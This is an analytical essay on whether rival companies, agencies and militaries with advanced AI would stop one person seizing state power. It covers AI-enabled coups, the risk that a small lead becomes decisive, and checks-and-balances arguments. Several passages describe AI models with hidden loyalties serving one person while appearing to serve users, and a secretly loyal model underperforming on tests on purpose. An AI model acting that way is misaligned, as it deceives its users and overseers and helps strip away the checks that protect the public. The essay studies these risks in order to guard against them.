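# Whether rival holders of advanced AI inside one country would stop a would-be sole ruler

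## Who holds advanced AI inside a country, and why it matters to one-person rule

Rulers depend on soldiers, police, tax officials, engineers and clerks to carry out their orders. When courts and elections have failed, the remaining check on a ruler is that enough of these people can block an order by refusing to carry it out. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work. The obvious candidates to replace it are other organisations in the same country that have capable AI of their own, such as rival companies, intelligence agencies, branches of the armed forces and perhaps regional governments. There is only a small, recent literature on whether these organisations would stop a person trying to take sole power, or would fall behind, join in or lose their AI first.

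The old limit is easiest to see in a military coup. Tom Davidson, who studies the subject at the research organisation Forethought, explained how coups work in a podcast interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who sees a coup as mostly a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to shoot each other, so they want to be on the winning side. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and wait. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army takes the silence as evidence that the claim is true and falls into line. In Davidson's example, a tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers would have preferred the old government, because they cannot tell what their colleagues think.

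A ruler who has won over the army still needs other people's cooperation to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such wide discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic regime, because it could not run the country without the people who disliked it. In settled democracies, winning over the army is itself difficult. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president would have little hope of getting their help in an illegal seizure of power.

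Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the limit at each of these points. Robots and drones could replace soldiers. AI systems could run surveillance and censorship that human officials might resist carrying out, and a general strike would lose most of its force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber-attack, and that can control robots. No army runs without soldiers today, but AI would not have to replace all of them, for the same reason that a tenth of an army can be enough. Davidson told Filan that a coup might succeed with 10 per cent of military AI systems loyal to the plotter, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

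Forethought argues that if everyone had access to advanced AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. Such wide access is far from certain, and most of the argument about one-person rule depends on whether it exists.

### AI-enabled coups and their three risk factors

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that used to need many human supporters. It can be sudden, as when military officers take the capital, or slow, as when an elected leader removes every check that the courts, legislature and press place on the office. Political scientists call the slow kind an executive coup, and Davidson's main example is Venezuela. Forethought lists three things that would make either kind more likely.

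*Singular loyalty* is an AI system's openly built-in obedience to one person above laws and institutions. A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human staff, but AI staff would follow whatever their makers trained them to follow. The most likely route to singular loyalty is an ordinary claim of authority. During a crisis, a head of state who is also commander-in-chief hurriedly asks that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do when an order is illegal. Military buyers already prefer compliant software. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An army has ordinary reasons to want such a tool, and a tool that seldom refuses isn't necessarily loyal to one person, but the old check on a leader was that staff could refuse.

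*Secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person while appearing to serve its users. Forethought thinks company chiefs are the most likely source. A chief executive whose engineers were already AI systems could tell them to build the disposition into the next generation. Each generation would then build it into the next, until copies reached the armed forces. As of April 2025, researchers could train models to deceive, though the deception was crude and easy to find. Auditors whose own AI was much weaker than the company's might miss a more sophisticated deception, so a rival with equally good AI would help a good deal in finding it.

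*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. One project may get far ahead of the others, or executives and officials inside a project may keep the best systems for themselves, citing security. Rival holders affect this factor most directly, because exclusive access nearly amounts to having no rival holders. It also contributes to the other two factors, since a person with the best AI can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army or how to hide a system's loyalty from inspectors.

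A would-be sole ruler, meaning a person who seeks unchecked control of a state, need not start out as its president. Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects as possible candidates, alongside heads of state and military officials. In one of its scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company, and the chief executive responds by ordering a robot workforce to build an army of tiny drones. The rivals depend on who tries to take power. A president would face companies and regional governments outside his control, and would compete with them for control of the army. A company chief's strongest rival would be the government, which has nearly all the weapons and the law on its side. The chief would have the best chance of success if the government ran on the company's software.

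### Four kinds of holder

Frontier AI means the most capable systems in existence at a given time, released or not. A *holder* is an organisation that can run frontier AI, or AI close to it, for its own purposes. Four kinds matter inside a country: companies, security agencies (intelligence services and national police), military services, and regional governments such as American states or Chinese provinces. What each could do with its AI depends on what else it has. Five things count most, the first of them being *model weights*, the numbers that a training run produces and that anyone with enough chips can copy and run. For the United States the holdings look roughly like this:

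| Holder | Model weights | Computing power | Armed force | Legal authority | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own frontier models | The most, owned or rented | Private guards | Property and contract only | Revenue and investors |
| Security agencies | Mostly companies' models, on contract | Some, much of it secret | Small armed units; strong cyber units | Powers of surveillance, secrecy and investigation | Budgets that Congress votes |
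| Military services | Mostly companies' models, on contract | Classified systems and rented cloud | Nearly all of it | Military command, under the president | The largest public budgets, also from Congress |
| Regional governments | Freely downloadable models; contracts | Little | Police; the National Guard, unless the president takes it over | State laws, courts and permits | State taxes and borrowing |

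No holder in the table has every resource listed. The companies have the models and the chips but no soldiers, while the military has soldiers but rents the models. A would-be sole ruler at the head of either would need something the other has, which is the simplest reason to think rivals might matter.

Regional governments barely count as holders of advanced AI. American states have police, legislatures and some say over where data centres go, but none has a frontier model. Chinese provinces are even less independent, because the Communist Party's central leadership appoints their leaders and the central military command controls the People's Armed Police.

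### Who leads in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in advanced AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among them, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that the order among the leaders changes every month and maybe every week, but the same three companies have stayed at the top. When Forethought wrote in April 2025, they were the only developers that had ever topped a well-known test of graduate-level science questions. Forethought expected the number of frontier projects to shrink as costs rose, governments centralised the work or one project's AI began to speed up its own research. The number has not shrunk in the twenty months since. This is only mild evidence that rivals will survive, because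 a leader whose AI was improving itself might look ordinary until shortly before it pulled far ahead.

The list is longer in China, where Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Even the food-delivery company Meituan released one in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That gap would matter less in a coup inside China than in a war, because the plotter's rivals would also have Chinese models. Because all these companies operate under a single ruling party, they may not be independent holders.

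The leading companies have more capable models than the ones they have released. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the record of how well Anthropic's models predict text. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on this record, identifies its last three models, from August, September and November, as unreleased. It places the November model well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI's equivalent record, published on 22 November, also includes an unreleased model.

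Unreleased models can matter to a state's security before anyone outside the company has used them. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the US government. Two rivals had the same dangerous knowledge in the same few months, as the hopeful view of rivalry would predict, but the government had it because the companies chose to share it.

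### Borrowed models

Most of the state's AI comes from these same companies. The Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on both its classified and unclassified systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). No American armed service or intelligence agency has announced a frontier model of its own, and less is public about their Chinese counterparts.

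An agency that wanted to train its own advanced model would probably find it harder to hire the researchers and run the long series of experiments behind the final training run than to get the chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models of 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, 凤凰网 reported. Doing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a hundred days would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which a rich agency could afford.

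Having access to AI is also not the same as using it. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in twenty minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build AI agents.

A government can also lose access to a model it doesn't own. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". When talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A San Francisco judge found a separate designation unlawful in August, but a federal appeals court upheld this one by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By then the military had moved most of its classified work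 to other suppliers, and Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

Other parts of the government can cut an agency off too. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed an account of half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, which handles America's electronic spying. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 later that month, after the White House imposed limits. An agency in that position keeps its AI only as long as both a company and a president allow it. If the would-be sole ruler is the company's chief, five agencies using that company's model are closer to one holder than to five.

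### What a rival can do, and what can happen to it

International relations scholars describe two ways that weaker states respond to the strongest, and both also apply to holders of advanced AI inside one country. *Balancing* is acting, alone or together, to stop the strongest party from dominating, as the European coalitions did against Napoleon. *Siding with the leader*, which political scientists call bandwagoning, is joining the strongest party for safety or reward, as Italy did when it entered the Second World War beside Germany in June 1940, days before France asked for an armistice.

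A rival holder of advanced AI may never get to choose whether to resist, because it can be absorbed or neutralised first. *Absorption* is bringing a rival under one's own control by purchase, law, contract or force, as the US government did with the railways in December 1917. *Neutralisation* leaves the rival in existence but unable to resist. In a mild case on 12 June 2026, an export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). Washington restored access for some "trusted" American firms after a fortnight (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*), and by 1 July it was preparing to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The government acted on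 national security grounds and nobody was seizing power, but the same order would also serve someone who was trying to.

How much any of this matters depends on how far ahead one holder is. A *lead* is how many months one holder is ahead of another. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader's AI can do at a given moment, and the same lead gives a larger gap when progress is faster. A *decisive advantage* is a gap large enough for the leader to overcome all opposition combined.

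People who have thought about the problem tend to take one of three positions. The first is that rivals check one another, because several holders of similar strength, none of whom wants to be ruled by another, would keep any one of them from ruling alone. The second is that the leader pulls too far ahead, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage before the others had time to act. The third is that the state absorbs its rivals, because a government with law, money and force can take over or disable the other holders long before any contest between their AI systems. These positions can be true at different times. A government might tolerate several companies for years, then take them over as soon as one began to pull ahead.

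## The case that rival holders would check one another

The idea that rivals could protect a country from one ruler is much older than AI. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that written limits would not keep officials within their powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Other officials had to resist those who overstepped, and they needed both the power and a personal reason to do so.

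Madison also gave tests for whether a rival is a real one. Its means of defence must match the danger of attack. Its members should depend as little as possible on the people they have to check for their appointments and pay. If another branch controls officials' pay, their independence is "merely nominal". Madison conceded that the branches could not all have equal power to defend themselves. His answer was to split the strongest branch, the legislature, into two houses and give the weaker executive an ally in one of them. The states added a second layer of security, since they and the federal government would control each other.

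These tests also apply to holders of advanced AI. An intelligence agency whose director the president can dismiss is a poor check on the president, though it might be a good one on a company chief. A company that sells mostly to the government fails the test of pay, while one with millions of private customers passes it. *Federalist No. 46*, a commentary by the gun-rights advocate David Kopel, gives an example of pay mattering in practice. It says the southern states' formal resistance to school desegregation ended when Congress cut off federal education money to segregated schools in 1964, not when presidents sent troops.

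### Madison's sum, with machines

In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison imagined the worst case, in which the federal government had raised the largest army the country could support and the army was completely devoted to it. He thought no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population under arms, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. They would face a militia of nearly half a million, with officers appointed by the states, and be outnumbered by between 17 and 20 to one.

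If each federal soldier directed twenty armed machines, each as good in a fight as one militiaman, the army of 25,000 would have 500,000 machines and the army of 30,000 would have 600,000. The militia would lose its advantage without the army recruiting anyone. Madison's limit on the army's size came from population, because soldiers had to come from the same people who fed and paid them. A machine army is limited instead by factories, chips and software. If the states' 500,000 militiamen also directed twenty machines each, the states would have ten million and the old ratio would return. Madison's calculation therefore works only if someone outside the plotter's control also has machines, and AI of comparable quality to run them.

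Madison's calculation stopped holding long before advanced AI existed. He thought Americans would never consent to a powerful permanent army, and Kopel estimates that he was right for about a century and a half. The United States has kept a large one since the Second World War, and nobody has used it to seize the country, probably because soldiers would refuse the order. If AI removes that protection, the country will again need rivals with comparable force, which it gave up when it built the army.

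Other parts of Madison's argument don't depend on numbers. He expected plenty of warning, because building an army for a tyrant would require voters to keep electing traitors who followed the same plan, while the states watched and went on paying. The first serious encroachment would alarm every state government at once, and they would write to each other and plan their resistance together. Well before any fighting, ordinary people could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, and state legislatures could obstruct them.

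Madison cared about organisation as much as weapons. He thought guns alone might not be enough for the peoples of Europe to overthrow their kings, but he was sure they would succeed if they also had local governments to direct them. By the same reasoning, a million people with freely downloadable models would be less of an obstacle to a would-be sole ruler than a few organisations that can act as a unit.

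### How competing companies constrain one another

The fullest modern version of the argument is in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a capable person can. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would change if the American government merged the leading AI projects into one, or shut down all but the leader. They think power would become more concentrated, for three reasons.

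First, rivals can expose one another. Rival companies have the technical skill to notice that a competitor is doing something wrong and a commercial interest in making it public. Suppose a company's chief has built a secret loyalty into its models. A competitor can buy access to those models, test them with its own, and hire engineers who have left. If there is only one project, the people with the skill to find the loyalty mostly work for the person who put it there. Competition also gives each company a reason to prove to customers that its AI doesn't favour its maker. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, adds that many developers would together put more effort into attacking models to find flaws than one organisation would. However, a rival can test only the models it can get access to, which excludes any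 that a company keeps internal.

Competition also gives the public access to more capable AI. A company with rivals has to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, while a monopolist can keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a rival. The more capable the AI that everyone else can buy, the harder it is for any developer to dominate them. This is happening today, but with a lag, since the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. The lag matters most for the capabilities that would decide a struggle for power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* predicts that developers will probably keep their strongest hacking and weapons-design abilities from the public for a long time, for good safety reasons. In the meantime, the AI available to the public would be excellent for most purposes but second-rate for resisting a coup.

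The third reason is that several AI projects would each be much less entangled with the government than a single project would be. Hadshar and Davidson expect any leading project to work closely with Washington, but a president has limited attention to divide among several. A single project would gain the state's money, secrets and legal powers, and the people who run the AI would no longer be separate from the people who run the government. With several companies, a president who wants something illegal has to ask several chief executives, any of whom may refuse or tell others.

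Someone who favours a single project could reply that rules can replace competition as a check. The law could oblige the project to sell access, publish its risk assessments and stay out of lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson answer that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The person in charge can quietly drop a policy, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals. They say they have not seen a convincing account of what would make a centralised project obey its checks once it had enormous power.

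*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls itself a rough research note and says it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, with a best guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. A footnote in the forum version says that fierce competition could instead help secret loyalties go undetected, by giving a chief executive a good excuse to move fast and skip the inspections that would have found them.

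In *AI, Centralization, and the One Ring* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that power corrupts mainly by insulating people from the rewards and punishments that keep everyone else decent. If there are several AI projects, the head of each still has to worry about how the others will respond. The others might punish a project that behaves badly, as well as anyone who refuses to join in punishing it. Customers with good AI of their own could demand evidence that a company's models have no secret loyalties. Cotton-Barratt calls the essay deliberately one-sided, but he still raises the worry that three or four projects could collude and rule together.

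### Defence and deterrence between equals

If several holders have AI of about the same quality and the head of one tries to take power, any of the others might be able to stop the attempt. A coup depends on nobody contradicting the plotters' claim to have won, and a rival with its own models and its own channels to the public could contradict it within minutes. The rival could also search the army's software for hidden loyalties and fix weaknesses before the plotter's AI exploited them.

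Equal strength offers rivals little protection if attacking is easier than defending. A commenter on the forum version thinks it is, at least for causing human extinction or loss of human control, citing engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons. The commenter also suspects that threats against a small number of people might be enough to take control. The comment is about AI systems that escape their makers, but a person with the same tools could make the same threats. A pandemic is less of a worry when the attacker is a would-be ruler, who presumably wants a working country to rule. Extortion is harder to answer because it leaves the country intact.

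The same reader compares each AI project to a draw from an urn in which some of the balls are catastrophic, so more projects mean more chances of disaster. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which is favourable to having many holders, also lists constant takeover attempts among the risks. Suppose there are five holders, and the chief of each has a 5 per cent chance of trying to become sole ruler. The chance that at least one tries is then about 23 per cent. Five holders are safer than one only if an attempt against four rivals is less than about a fifth as likely to succeed as an attempt against none. That seems achievable when the rivals are strong and alert, but it isn't guaranteed.

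Rivals may also make takeover attempts rarer. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* what the leader gains by winning, and *L* what the leader loses by failing, both compared with not trying. A self-interested leader should try only if *qV* is larger than (1 − *q*)*L*, that is, if *q* exceeds *L*/(*V* + *L*). If the loss would equal the gain, the leader needs better than even odds. If the loss would be four times the gain, the leader needs better than 80 per cent. Each capable rival lowers *q*, and enough of them could push it below the threshold. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that leaders may think about seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so removing the opportunity could prevent most attempts.

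Deterrence fails when a leader has little to lose or doesn't know that the rivals are strong. For a chief executive whose company the government is about to break up, or a president who expects prison after leaving office, *L* is small and even poor odds look worth taking. Secret capabilities may help rivals in a fight, but they can't deter a leader who doesn't know about them, and outsiders know least about the leading companies' strongest models.

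### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

OpenAI was founded as a deliberate rival to Google in AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought the British laboratory DeepMind the year before and was far ahead of everyone else. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and by OpenAI itself. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. The following March its co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that many agents with about the same capabilities could "keep any one bad actor in check", which is nearly the whole theory. Musk approved the answer, and a month later he wrote that OpenAI was created because no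 one company or person should control AI's power.

The founders' commitment to spreading the technology weakened quickly. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the group that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits. Musk agreed. The founders kept the plan to be a strong competitor, which does less to equip the public with AI than the original plan would have.

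By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that OpenAI later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They said Altman had been a real counterbalance to Musk and admitted that they had nearly given way themselves, partly because they were thinking about their shares. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the same quarrel as a struggle over who would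 be chief executive. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself in court, and founders have good reason to describe their company as the one that will stop the others. Still, the founders wrote these messages privately, years before the lawsuit. The emails show that fear of a leader can prompt people to create a new holder, and the attempt worked in the sense that Google no longer stands alone. In early 2018 Musk had put OpenAI's prospects against Google close to zero, writing that even a tie-up with Tesla had only a small chance of making a "counterweight to Google". The emails are also a warning, because within two years of starting OpenAI the founders were accusing one another of wanting the power they had set out to deny to Google.

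### Private owners against a government takeover

Competition between companies does little to check a would-be sole ruler if the government owns them all. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues for keeping advanced AI in private companies whose shares people worldwide can buy. The government would still regulate the companies and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to confiscate the companies. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already roughly fits this model, so his proposal is partly an argument for keeping that arrangement.

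Bostrom's main argument about power is that private ownership creates "a kind of dual veto". The company has the AI, the government has the law and the police, and a person who controls one still needs the other. Nationalisation would merge the two inside what he calls the security state, where few people can see what happens. His example is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman, the vice-president, didn't know about it until after President Roosevelt died.

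Wide ownership is meant to give an AI company defenders. If a president seized the company, the politicians, pension funds, rich families and foreign investors who held its shares would lose money, so they would have a motive to resist. Like Madison's checks and balances, this ties private interests to the defence of an institution. Bostrom suggests making seizure harder still by placing data centres abroad, or by designing them to shut down unless enough foreign governments keep sending a coded signal.

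This motive protects property, though, and a ruler could take away people's liberty without taking their property. Shareholders have a reason to oppose a president who confiscates their company. They have much less reason to oppose one who leaves their shares alone and asks only for the company's cooperation, or a chief executive whose grab for power would make them rich. A few people can also control a company that many own. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry one vote each and others, partly for founders, carry a thousand. A founder with 1 per cent of the shares, all of the thousand-vote kind, would have about 91 per cent of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. Bostrom would prefer to spread the votes widely too.

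A deeper problem with the dual veto is that it weakens as the company and the government grow closer. Bostrom expects AI to move too fast for ordinary regulation and says effective oversight may need an unusually close connection between the two, with officials inside the company or a formal partnership. He also takes no position on whether there should be one AI company or several. With a single private company and the government, a country would have two centres of power, which is better than one, but they would have to stay independent of each other.

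### What the argument depends on

Even people who favour having several projects don't think that is enough. *AI-Enabled Coups* says that with multiple, similarly capable companies there would still be a serious risk of executives or senior officials using their positions to seize power. Power can concentrate inside each company while the number of companies stays the same. As AI takes over the research, the human researchers who might have noticed something wrong leave, and a few executives end up directing the whole workforce. They may also hide how good their systems are. A secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform on tests, and when Forethought wrote in April 2025, developers had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do. Rivals might then believe a company was about as strong as they were when its chief had a much more capable system. If one person controlled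 each of five companies, those five people could make a deal more easily than five organisations whose employees would have to go along with it.

Rival AI companies, however many there are, can check a would-be ruler only if they are comparably capable, independent of that ruler and willing to act. They must be comparable in the skills a takeover would use, not just in the products they sell. If the would-be ruler is the president, independence means having customers, chips and legal protection that the president cannot take away. Even a capable, independent rival may see what is happening and decide not to resist, because it would suffer heavy losses while everyone shared the benefit, or because it expects the new ruler to need a supplier. Madison could assume willingness because state politicians stood to lose their own offices if the federal government won. It is less obvious what the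 head of an AI company would lose.

Rivals also need time to notice the attempt, agree on what it is and respond. If each of these four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. In reality the conditions are connected, and the other three may depend on time. The states in Madison's argument would have had years to watch a federal army grow, whereas an AI company that trails the leader by a few months might have only those months to act.

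## The case that the leader would pull too far ahead

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a lead of a few months could come to matter much more than it has so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, and their AI has been similar enough that most customers could swap ChatGPT for Claude without losing much. If AI came to speed up AI research enormously, each month would bring far more progress, and a company a few months behind would have much weaker AI than the leader. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at about the time AI matches human researchers would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than all its competitors'.

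Cotra expects that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. They will use it to find flaws in software, detect fraud, filter propaganda and defend against drones. This works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attacker's. If one company were far ahead, the only AI good enough to guard against its systems would be its own.

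The company could then sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on it. If the company's chief had trained the AI to put the chief's orders first, it would be as if the government were staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

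### What a three-month lead could be worth

*Effective compute* is the computing power used in training, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the training methods. If a leader's effective compute grows by a factor *G* every year and a rival follows the same path *L* years later, the leader always has *G*<sup>*L*</sup> times as much as the rival. For a three-month lead, *L* is 0.25.

| Lead | *G* = 10 | *G* = 1,000 | *G* = 1,000,000 |
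|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 5.6 times | 32 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |

These growth rates are illustrative. Raising *G* from 10 to 1,000 means tripling the pace of progress, since three years' growth at the old rate would fit into one. Raising it to 1,000,000 means multiplying the pace by six. If the pace only doubled, *G* would rise from 10 to 100, and the value of a three-month lead would rise from 1.8 times to 3.2 times.

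The change could come quickly. Suppose both companies are growing tenfold a year when the leader's growth jumps to a thousandfold a year, and the rival's does the same three months later. During those three months, the leader's advantage grows from 1.8 times to 5.6 times, even though the rival stays only three months behind.

The formula assumes that the rival won't fall further behind in calendar time, which may be wrong. If AI doubled the leader's pace while the rival's stayed the same, the lead would grow each month by a month of progress at the rival's pace. But a rival that copied the leader's methods could shorten the lead.

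Effective compute is also not the same as power. AI developers have generally had to multiply the effective compute used in training several times over for each noticeable improvement in what a model can do, so thirty-two times as much would not make a company thirty-two times as likely to win a fight. But a much smaller gap could be enough if it let the leader read a rival's secret messages while the rival could not read the leader's.

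### How far apart the competitors are

The leading companies' public models have similar ratings on a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. They would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's only about 61 per cent of the time, though DeepSeek was 79 points behind. But many people can't tell which of two good answers is better, and their votes are weak evidence of which model would be better at hacking or AI research.

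Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag equals 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. At the current pace of two points a month, a four-month lag is a modest handicap. If the pace doubled and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be 16 points.

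Other measures give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used another index and found a lag of 3.4 months in June 2026, within a historical range of 2.2 to 9.8 months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work, such as resisting a coup.

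Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows how close the best open-weight models can get to the leading ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published results for, and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

All these comparisons leave out the leading companies' internal models. If a company's best system were three months ahead of anything it had released, a rival that appeared four months behind would be seven months behind. The companies also have far more computing power to run their models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that a company uses its AI something like 10,000 times as much as an ordinary customer does.

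Leads have stayed short partly because ideas spread. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and work out how competitors built their products. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable one in January 2025 and published its method. A follower can make a lot of progress on public knowledge alone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient, nearly doubling every year.

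But ideas take about as long to spread when progress is fast as when it is slow, so if copying an important idea takes four months, a rival will stay about four months behind. With thousandfold growth a year, a four-month lead is a tenfold lead. Ideas might also spread more slowly once AI systems do the research, because those systems don't leave for a competitor or talk about their work at conferences, and a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who can take its ideas elsewhere.

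### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Cotra's argument depends on AI making AI research much faster. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's computing power, staffing, employee surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

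The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, which suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the finding harder to check, but they also show a company with a possible lead trying to stop its ideas from spreading. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

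Anthropic's faster progress has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, responds to METR's assessment by looking at each company's record separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the second change, one might expect the whole industry to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace. Instead each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have been later to use the same training method at scale. This would mean that OpenAI progressed at double speed for a time, using an important new technique, and still lost its lead.

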